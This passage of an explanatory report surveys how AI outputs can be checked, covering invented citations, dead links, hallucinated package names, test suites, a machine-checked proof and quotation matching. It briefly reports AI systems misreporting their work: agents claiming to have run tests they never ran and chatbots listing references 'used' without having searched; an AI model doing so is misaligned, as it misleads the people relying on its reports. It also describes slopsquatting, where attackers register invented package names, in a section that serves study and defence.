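| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 23.3% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 32.0% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.2% | 48.9% | 28.9% |

If an auditor counted every unverified citation as fabricated, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 39.6% instead of 15.8%. Ignoring the failed requests can also mislead. DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same share of non-retrievable citations, but among citations whose lookup finished, that share is 35% for DeepSeek and 41% for Gemini.

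A non-retrievable citation may still be real, because the two databases omit some books, guidelines and journals. Allaf and Ozcan looked up all 143 DOIs in the answers that had no verified citation, and none of them existed. This is strong evidence of fabrication in those answers, but they were the most suspicious ones, and the check could not cover citations without a DOI. The test was also harder than ordinary use, since 45 of the 100 questions mentioned something invented, such as a non-existent bracket system.

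### Chatbots as patients use them

Two studies used the free web versions of chatbots, which is closer to how patients use them. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2* (Uçar, Bostan and colleagues, 2026) put 20 questions about the skin disease rosacea to the three chatbots in December 2025. After each answer, the researchers asked for the "specific external references used". ChatGPT and DeepSeek always gave some. Depending on the question, 18–50% of ChatGPT's references and 10–58% of DeepSeek's were untraceable. Claude gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions.

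Web search was off, so the chatbots had not looked anything up. Any list of references "used" was therefore misleading, even if every paper on it was real. Checking whether the papers existed would not reveal this.

In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested free chatbots in April 2025 on questions from parents of children facing surgery. DeepSeek fabricated 33% of its references. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 85% of its references were to unspecified guidelines, which are hard to look up. All the references from OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, were real, but the clinicians who reviewed the answers gave it five of the nine most serious safety warnings.

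### What a dead link shows

Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages by their addresses. A program can request each page and read the status code the server returns. Code 404 means the server found no page at that address, and 410 means the page is gone. Code 403 means the server refused the request, often because it blocks automated visitors. A timeout or a server error (a code of 500 or above) may be temporary.

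A 404 error can mean that an address was invented or that a real page has vanished, so researchers look the address up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed. If it doesn't, they class the address as hallucinated. But some real pages were never archived, so this method wrongly classes their addresses as hallucinated once the pages disappear.

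Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, applied this method to real conversations that 613 users had donated. These are the percentages of all cited links:

| Chatbot | Links cited | Page loads | Gone, archived | Gone, no archived copy | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 168,510 | 86.1% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 5,668 | 88.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 9.2% |
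| Grok | 1,950 | 91.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek | 7,610 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

Even the small share of links without an archived copy probably overstates how many the chatbots invented. About 97% of those links had appeared in the chatbot's search results, and a search engine would rarely return a page that never existed. For ChatGPT, 2.0% of links from search results had no archived copy, compared with 1.0% of links that the model had supplied itself. If the method mainly detected invented links, the second rate should be higher. Gaps in the archive raise these figures, although Amani and colleagues call them a conservative lower bound.

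Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found higher rates in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They examined the links that eight assistants with web search and two research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, gave in their answers to 100 research questions. Between 3.0% and 8.8% of the assistants' links had neither a working page nor an archived copy. None of the roughly 109 dead links from four OpenAI assistants had an archived copy. If those pages had once existed, the archive would probably have had copies of some of them, so it is more likely that the assistants invented the links.

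The two research agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the assistants. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight assistants. The combined rate therefore reflects Google's agent more than research agents in general.

Blocked requests can distort such rates far more than gaps in the archive. In a larger test by Rao and colleagues, 18% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, which limits automated checks. The researchers opened a sample by hand, found that the pages worked, and counted all the Reddit links as live. GPT-5.1's share of dead links was then 8.5%, but it would have been 26.7% if they had counted the Reddit links as dead.

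## Can code be checked by looking up what it names and running it?

Software packages are easier to look up than web links because a registry shows definitively whether a package exists. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers add to their own. Python programmers get most of theirs from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. The command `pip install requests` looks for a package with exactly that name on PyPI, which returns a 404 error if there is none. An auditor can also check code by running it, which isn't possible with citations.

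Package names have to match exactly, because two names that differ by one letter are different packages, possibly by different people. Citation audits, by contrast, ignore small differences between titles. Some languages can't be checked this way. Lanyado points out in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Go has no central registry, so its packages are scattered over many websites.

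Security researchers began studying the package names that models invent because anyone can register an unused name. In an attack known as slopsquatting, someone finds out which names a model tends to invent, publishes malicious code under one of them, and waits for programmers to install it.

### Two large counts

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) gave programming tasks to 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples. About half the tasks were questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and which the task needed. They compared the answers with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

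The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those names were not on the lists. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The team then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

The researchers also asked four of the models whether particular names were valid Python packages. Three of them were right more than 75% of the time about names they had produced themselves. So a model could often recognise an invented name when asked, even though it had used that name in its code.

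Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026, which gave 199,840 outputs. Churilov took the names from install commands and import statements in the outputs. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, checks each name against the live registries in the following way:

1. Two separate services look up the name, for example PyPI's main interface and a second one that PyPI also runs.
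2. A code of 200 means the package exists and 404 means it is absent. Anything else, such as a server error, counts as unknown.
3. The name counts as absent only if both services return 404 in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.
4. If the package exists, its creation date decides. A package that someone registered after the model had named it still counts as invented.

The fourth step matters because the checks took place more than six months after the models wrote the code. By then, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. A plain lookup in November would have classed those 25 as real.

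Only 21 of the 2,464 names were classed as unknown, mostly because a creation date was missing or unclear. None of the 14,821 requests ran into a rate limit or a server error, whereas failed requests were common in the orthodontics test.

Churilov's dating rule shows whether an install command would have failed on the day the model gave it. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's training data ended. A model without web access cannot have known of such a package, so it must have guessed the name. The paper's rule therefore shows more about what the model knew than Churilov's does, but less about what happens to the user.

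The five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. These rates are close to those of the commercial models of 2024, and the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others. But the comparison over time is rough, because Spracklen's team got many of its package names by asking models for lists. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

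### What an outdated list and correct code had added

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. The corrections removed 1,592 (20%) of the 7,955 mentions those versions had counted as invented.

| Reason for removal | Mentions |
|---|---:|
| Correct import name of a real package | 906 |
| Name that the registry's rules do not allow | 305 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 299 |
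| Unknown | 75 |
| Other | 7 |

The largest group is correct code. A Python package can have different names for installing and importing. For example, programmers install `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`. An auditor who looks up "cv2" as a package name may find nothing and blame the model. The 299 errors in the third row occurred because the list was older than some of the packages.

Some of these errors had looked like strong findings because the models agreed. Only 54 of the 2,299 PyPI names in the earlier count (about 2%) turned out to be correct import names, but among the 121 names that all five models had written, 26 (about 21%) were correct. An apparent mistake shared by every model is therefore a reason to re-examine the check.

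*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) tested six models on 189 realistic tasks involving well-known libraries. Every failed PyPI lookup came from the import names "cv2" and "dateutil", which are both correct, so none of the 1,134 samples contained a hallucinated import.

Standard-library modules can distort the count in a similar way, because they come with the language and the registry need not list them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, which would have been 32.3% without a correction for these modules. Churilov found no such modules among the suspicious names, so the size of this error depends on how the auditor extracts the names.

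A name that exists may still be the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) followed the lookup with a classifier for whether a package looks trustworthy, based on signals such as its number of maintainers. Of its 179 flags, 90 were for names that PyPI does list, which the paper describes as squats or low-quality lookalikes. However, 54 of those 90 were for "pil", "faiss", "tabula", "haystack", "camelot" and "skimage", which are the correct import names of well-known packages. The program corrected import names only after a 404 error, so it could not clear a correct import if someone had registered a package under the same name. The flags therefore do not distinguish `pip install pil`, which would be a mistake, from `import PIL`, which is correct.

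How often models invent names also depends on the task. The models Churilov tested invented 2.3–3.1% of packages on Stack Overflow questions and 4.8–5.4% on tasks written by a language model. In Raj and Sahu's test, a small Llama model failed to produce code without a flagged name on 0–10% of prompts in several routine categories and on up to 73% of prompts designed to provoke invented names. These figures may not hold for products that search the web or use a tool such as *PackMonitor* (2026), which prevents a model from naming nonexistent packages.

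### One model, best and worst

In Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package mention but the lowest per prompt. It returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Churilov calls these cases refusals, and they lower the per-prompt rate because an empty answer cannot contain an invented package.

If a model refuses a share $f$ of prompts, and a share $g$ of all its outputs contain an invented package, then the share among the prompts it answered is

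$$a = \frac{g}{1-f}$$

For GPT-5.4-mini this is 2.15% divided by 0.685, or 3.1%. The last column of the table applies the formula to all five models.

| Model | Refused | Invented, per package mention | Outputs with an invention, all prompts | Outputs with an invention, answered prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
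| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks in the middle when only answered prompts are counted, so refusals explain only part of its change in rank. The rest comes from how many packages each model names, since a model that names more has more chances to invent one. Churilov's counts imply about 0.7 packages per answer for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

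A programmer deciding whether to trust a particular name needs the rate of invented names per mention. Someone estimating how many invented names reach users needs the rate per prompt, but a model that refused every prompt would get the best possible score, zero. The rate among answered prompts avoids this problem, though it would make a model that refuses the hardest tasks look better than it is. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so its refusal rate may differ in ordinary use.

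### Download counts as evidence of real use

All these rates come from prompts that researchers chose. Registries can also provide evidence from deployment, because they count downloads. If a researcher publishes a harmless package under an invented name, later downloads show that a person or program tried to install it. Citation indexes don't provide similar evidence, because nobody can see how many readers searched for a paper that does not exist.

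Lanyado tried this by uploading an empty package named "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept recommending. Automated scanners download every new package, so Lanyado also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to see how many downloads came from scanners. The "huggingface-cli" package got more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months, by Lanyado's count. Installation instructions for a research project at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, included "huggingface-cli".

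It is less clear that language models caused the downloads. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000, and notes that the origin of the downloads is uncertain. It also says that a tool with this name exists but belongs to the `huggingface_hub` package. Someone who knew the tool could easily type the wrong install command without a chatbot's help.

The origin of "react-codeshift" is better documented. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, found the name in 237 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. No such package had ever existed, and the name looks like a blend of two real ones, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen traced all 237 cases to one change to one repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 "skills", which are instruction files for AI agents. A language model had written them,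 apparently without human review. At least two of the files told agents to run `npx react-codeshift`, a command that downloads and runs the package. Other users then copied the files, and one translated the instructions into Japanese.

Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package because mirrors and scanners fetch it. Unused packages then usually drop to zero, but this one had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 downloads over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but a person running the same command would be counted in the same way.

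The 237 repositories trace back to a single invented name that people copied, so they are strong evidence of how little people check such files but almost no evidence of how often models invent packages. The 12 later downloads show that the invented name was in use, but they don't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many install commands agents run in total. Once a researcher registers the name, a lookup also no longer returns the 404 error that showed the package didn't exist.

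### From function names to tests

A real package can still lack the function that a program calls. An auditor can check by searching the package's source code, but needs the right version because functions are added and removed over time. The check is easy when the code is public. In *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Daniel Stenberg describes AI-written reports of security holes in curl, the widely used data-transfer program he leads. Some named functions that curl does not contain, which a text search would reveal immediately. Others raised false alarms about `strcpy`, a common function that can be dangerous if used carelessly. A lookup can confirm that `strcpy` exists, but not whether a particular use of it is safe.

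Compiling checks all the names together. In languages such as Rust, the compiler rejects a program that calls an undefined function or passes text where a number belongs. Python usually reports a missing function only when it runs the line that calls it, so an invented function on a rarely used line can go unnoticed for years.

A program that compiles may do something other than what the user asked for. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), which classifies hallucinations in code, found that conflicts with the user's requirements were especially frequent. For example, a program that sorts a list by name when the user asked for it by date can run without errors, and every function it calls can exist.

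Tests catch some of these errors by running the program on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the expected results. They are a stronger check than compiling, but only for the cases somebody thought to include. Curl has thousands of tests, but according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026), the project still confirmed 81 vulnerabilities between January and November 2026. Separately, an agent may say it ran tests that it never ran.

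The same post describes AI agents using such a set of tests to turn curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. Stenberg says the agents needed only to polish the result until the tests passed. During those weeks curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs, and the Rust version has none of those fixes. Passing the tests showed that the copy behaved like curl in the tested cases, but it presumably also reproduced any bugs that the tests had missed.

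### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every case. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

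Successful compilation was only one of the four conditions that the communities checked. Another was that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but forgets to require that the two numbers be prime, Lean will accept a proof of the trivial statement that remains. The risk of such a mistake was small here because the statement was written by Loeffler and Stoll, not by Alpöge or Claude. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how they had already written it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where other experts could examine it.

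The proof also has to prove that statement. A changed definition or an added axiom somewhere in the 17 million lines could make a false theorem appear true. The communities therefore put the statement into a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems rely on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

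The checker itself must also work. Lean's kernel once had a bug that could have let a false proof through, which the developers fixed within four hours, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report. To guard against such bugs, people exported the whole proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran several independently written checkers on it, one of which took 27 minutes and 42 seconds. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, which would be a weakness if his were the only ones. But dozens of people compiled the library themselves and got the same file.

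This is about as far as easy checking can go. A model's confidence, motives and past errors are irrelevant to whether the proof holds. People still had to judge whether the statement was the right one, which they could do because it is short. The check also doesn't explain the result. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof only as source code, without a paper, so a reader can be certain that the hypothesis is true without knowing why.

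### Reports that take experts hours to check

The vulnerability reports sent to curl are also about code and largely AI-written, but checking them takes a lot of work. Someone who knows the code has to work out whether the reported flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it and how much harm it could do.

According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), each report occupied three or four members of the security team for half an hour to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, whereas an automatic package lookup takes about a second. About 20% of the reports submitted in the first half of 2025 were "AI slop", and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. The team therefore spent at least 30 hours reading reports for every vulnerability it found.

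Curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem from March, when almost every report showed signs of AI use and most were very good. Ending the payments probably discouraged careless submitters, but the models had also improved. The improvement in reports can't be attributed to either cause alone, so the share of bad reports was never a reliable measure of the models.

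Better reports did not reduce the work. By late May the team was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026). A plausible report needs a full investigation, whereas a bad one can often be dismissed quickly. Since 26 October, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), the project has asked people to post reports of low and medium severity on its public GitHub page, where outsiders can help assess them.

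In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes how Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities at once in November 2026. Many included a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem, so the maintainers could confirm some of the behaviour by running code, but they still had to decide what it meant. They confirmed 5 reports as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as not bugs, and rejected 1 as completely wrong.

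Of these reports, 11% described vulnerabilities and 91% described real faults, including the vulnerabilities. The 11% figure depends on the maintainers' standards, since curl had recently made its criteria for a low-severity vulnerability stricter. The report that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

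## Can quotations be checked by matching them to their sources?

A direct quotation is a claim that certain words appear in a certain source. Once an auditor has the source's text, a program can search for those words in a fraction of a second. The search has to allow for harmless differences in spelling and layout, but if it is too lenient, it will accept quotations whose meaning has changed. Even when the words match, the auditor still has to check whether the quotation supports the claim it is cited for.

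### Exact, normalised and elided matches

The strictest search compares the texts character by character. It rejects many accurate quotations, because a straight apostrophe and a curly one are different characters, and so are a space and a line break. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, therefore accept a quotation that matches in any of three ways:

- **Exact:** every character is the same.
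- **Normalised:** the texts match after the program has put both in lower case, made quotation marks and dashes uniform, reduced each run of spaces to one, and removed reference numbers, bullets and table markup.
- **Elided:** the quotation contains an ellipsis, and the pieces around it appear in the source in the same order. The program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer ones must remain.

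Normalising a quotation rarely changes its meaning, but an ellipsis can reverse it. Suppose a guideline contains the sentence "Low-dose aspirin is not recommended for adults over 70". The elided rule would accept "Low-dose aspirin is … recommended for adults over 70", because both pieces appear in the source in the right order. This loophole hardly affects the experiment's results, since elided matches made up at most 2.1% of the quotations from 13 of the 14 models tested, and 7.3% of those from GPT-4.1-mini.

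### How a loose threshold passes a reversed quotation

Fuzzy matching accepts a quotation if it is similar enough to some passage in the source. This helps with text from PDF files, where the conversion often garbles words. A common measure of similarity is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching words and $T$ is the total number of words in the two passages.

In an invented example, a source reads "The drug did not reduce the risk of stroke in patients over the age of 65", which has 16 words. One model quotes it without the "not". All 15 remaining words match, so the ratio is 30/31, or 0.97. Another model quotes all 16 words correctly, but the PDF conversion has garbled two words of the source, so the ratio is 28/32, or 0.88. A threshold of 0.9 would accept the reversed quotation and reject the accurate one, and no threshold would accept only the accurate one.

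Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system in real use that has a much looser rule. It compares papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with earlier work, and its developers have published reports on more than 500 submissions. When the system's language model judges that an earlier paper undermines a claim to novelty, it must quote both papers. A program then compares pieces of each quotation with the source and calculates

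$$\text{confidence} = 0.7\,c + 0.3\,h$$

Here $h$ is the share of pieces in which at least 60% of the words match, and $c$ is the average share of matching words in those pieces. The program halves the score if the matching passages are far apart, and it accepts any quotation that scores above 0.6.

If the stroke quotation counts as one piece, $c$ and $h$ are both 1, and it gets the highest possible score. If only the longest unbroken run of matching words counts, 12 out of 15, it would still score 0.86. The threshold excludes very little. A one-piece quotation with only 60% of its words right scores 0.72. If the program follows the formula as printed, a quotation with one genuine piece and nine invented ones would score 0.73, because $c$ ignores the pieces that failed.

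The rule should still catch quotations that the model made up entirely, which is its main purpose. *OpenNovelty* also tells users to check every such finding against the papers. An audit of wording would be safer if it used the fuzzy match only to find the passage and then listed the words that differ, since a missing "not" would be easy to see in that list.

### Clinical answers with a quotation for every claim

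*Verifiable by Construction* tested whether 14 models could make their answers easy to check by quoting evidence for each claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions from 74 sections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Some asked for a fact, some described a patient, and some asked how to discuss a treatment with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash picked the relevant guideline sections for each question, and all the models received the same sections.

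The instructions asked for two or three sentences based only on those sections. After each claim, the model had to name a section and copy a short passage from it word for word. The evaluation then had four steps:

1. DeepSeek V4 Flash identified the sentences that made a clinical claim.
2. A program checked whether a quotation followed each claim.
3. The program searched for the quotation in the section that the model had named.
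4. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the matching quotations supported the whole claim, part of it or none of it.

The first two columns of figures in the table are shares of quotations, and the last two are shares of claims.

| Model | Exact match | Match by any rule | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by quotations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% |
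| GPT-5-mini | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88.5% | 94.5% | 96.5% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 98.9% | 94.5% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.6% | 98.8% | 97.9% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% | 72.0% |
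| GLM-4.7 Flash | 61.7% | 78.8% | 55.2% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.0% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% |

Most models copied text almost perfectly, and only three small ones often failed. The choice of matching rule matters most for those three. With exact matching alone, 55% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations would fail, compared with 31% under all three rules. A genuine sentence also fails if the model names the wrong section, so the 31% is not a fabrication rate.

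The results also depend on the rule for linking quotations to claims. The main analysis linked each quotation only to the nearest claim before it, but GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its quotations at the end of the answer. When the team let each quotation cover up to five preceding claims, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's claims with a matching quotation rose from 36% to 63%.

These conditions favoured the models because every question came from a guideline section that contained the answer. Zhang and colleagues expect worse results where the evidence is missing. A model may be more likely to invent a quotation in such cases.

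### Genuine quotations that leave part of the claim unsupported

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash copied every quotation correctly, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of Opus's claims and 74% of Gemini's. Across all 14 models, 7,049 claims had at least one quotation that matched its source. The judge found 55% of these claims fully supported, 43% partly supported and just under 2% unsupported or contradicted.

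Usually the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 said that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quoted passage recommended low-dose aspirin for this purpose but didn't mention the twelfth week. Less often, the claim made a recommendation sound stronger than it was or applied it to more patients.

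The missing detail was usually in the material the model had read. For partly supported claims with an unsupported detail, the team had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the same guideline sections for the missing evidence, and a program checked that each passage it returned was verbatim. Counting claims as supported when this search found the evidence raised Opus's share from 37% to 85%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from quoting too little, and the 37% is a better measure of how well a reader can check Opus's answers than of how often they are wrong.

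The wording of the request also explains some of this. The original instructions asked for a "SHORT" passage. When the team asked instead for a passage that supported every point in the claim, Opus's share rose to 54%. Some of that increase may be chance, because two repeats with the original instructions had given 43%. Opus also wrote longer claims than GPT-5.4, and longer claims contain more to support, but GPT-5.4 did better at every length. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 72% of its claims of at least 35 words, compared with 28% for Opus.

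Unlike the text search, the support check relies on a model's judgement. Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 examples without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their labels matched its verdicts on 91% and 89% of them. With a stricter judge, Grok 4.3, the support rate among claims with a matching quotation fell from 38% to 30% for Opus and from 77% to 64% for GPT-5.4. The exact rates therefore depend on the judge, but GPT-5.4's rate was far higher than Opus's with both judges.

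### Quotations in answers about the news

The largest check of quotations in chatbots' news answers used journalists instead of a program. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions based on real audience searches. With each question, they asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally blocked chatbots from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

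In the study, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. For quotations, they checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. They could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, which were those that materially affected that aspect of the answer.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant issues with the quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini (290 answers) and 4% for Copilot (190 answers). The combined rate for ChatGPT and Perplexity, calculated from these figures, was roughly 11%.

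The 12% is a share of answers, so the rate per quotation could be quite different. It also covers more than invention. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists four types of error, and a text search would handle each of them differently:

| Error | Example from the study | What a text search would show |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | Gemini quoted a description of Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" | No match in the cited source |
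| Altered quotation | Perplexity changed the end of a European Parliament statement on Turkey | No exact match, but probably a fuzzy one |
| Wrong speaker | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a minister's words, "balanced and fair" | An exact match |
| Missing quotation marks | Perplexity mixed copied sentences with paraphrase | Nothing, unless the program compares the whole answer with the source |

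The statement on Turkey is a real example of an error like the dropped "not". In the original, the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but in Perplexity's version they "remain unmet". In the English translation, the change affects only the last two words of a 19-word quotation, so a loose matcher would almost certainly accept it.

The same matcher would probably reject a misquotation that changes the meaning less. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader on "drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000, where the BBC had reported "savage pay cuts". Only 7 of the quotation's 14 words appear in the same order in the original, though the meaning is much the same. The answer also included two quotations that the BBC could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else.

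The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since they want regulators to act on how chatbots use their reporting. However, anyone with the source can repeat the comparison for a particular quotation, while a judgement about missing context is harder to check. The larger problem is that the rates describe products users no longer get, since ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the study came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat it regularly, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures.

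The time required is one obstacle to repeating the audit. Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, although most of that work didn't involve quotations. A program could first search the sources for each quotation. Journalists would then examine the quotations without an exact match and check that the others were attributed to the right speaker.

### Sources that outsiders cannot search

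Failing to find a quotation is weak evidence that it was invented if the auditor has the wrong text or only part of it. News sites revise articles after publication, so a genuine quotation may be gone by the time of the audit. Other articles are behind paywalls. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini took a claim from Wikipedia, which cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. The broadcaster's reviewers therefore could not trace the claim to its origin.

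Finding the words in a second-hand source does not prove that the person said them either. ChatGPT quoted the former Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he called the trade war "stupid". The chatbot may have turned their paraphrase into a quotation. False quotations from court opinions in legal filings are easier to establish because the opinions have an official text, while a remark to reporters may exist in several versions.

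A text search alone cannot match a translated quotation to its source. If a Lithuanian answer quotes an English speech, the two texts have almost no words in common. A bilingual reader can judge whether the meaning is right. A program could translate the quotation back into English before searching, but a sentence can be translated correctly in many ways, so the program would have to accept approximate matches and could accept a quotation that omits a "not".

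Quotations that newspapers and books take from private interviews are even harder to check. The person quoted can deny having said the words, but outsiders cannot tell who is right unless the writer kept notes or a recording.

### Recordings and transcripts

When a model transcribes speech, the recording itself is the reference. The transcript claims that someone said every word in it, and a listener can check this without knowing the subject. The usual measure is the word error rate:

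$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the program got wrong, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added and $N$ the number actually spoken. This measure can hide an invented passage. If the program adds a made-up 12-word confession during a pause in a 9,000-word interview, the error rate rises by only 0.13 percentage points. An auditor should therefore count runs of added words separately, and listen to the places where the transcript has text but nobody is speaking.

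A broadcaster's own transcript can't always replace the recording. Gemini quoted a Radio France segment as saying "ce n'est pas un coucou nazi, non, non" ("it's not a Nazi hello, no, no"). The official transcript has "c'était pas" ("it wasn't") and no "non, non", so the EBU study counted the quotation as altered. But transcribers sometimes leave out repeated words, so only the recording could show whether the speaker said "non, non".

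Reference texts can also come from a model. In the clinical experiment, GPT-4o had converted the guidelines' figures and tables into text, including descriptions of their layout, and the program searched this text along with the original prose. A perfect match with GPT-4o's text shows that the answer agrees with that text, which may differ from the original figure or table.

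## Which numbers in a model's answer can be checked cheaply?

A text search can confirm that a number appears in a source, but the number may belong to a different year or company from the one in the answer. The right check depends on where the number came from:

| Kind of number | Examples | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from other figures in the answer | Totals, percentages, growth rates, p-values | Repeat the calculation |
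| Published in a structured record | Company accounts, official statistics, details of registered trials | Look it up |
| In no public record | Results of a private survey, an unpublished data set, a forecast | No direct check |

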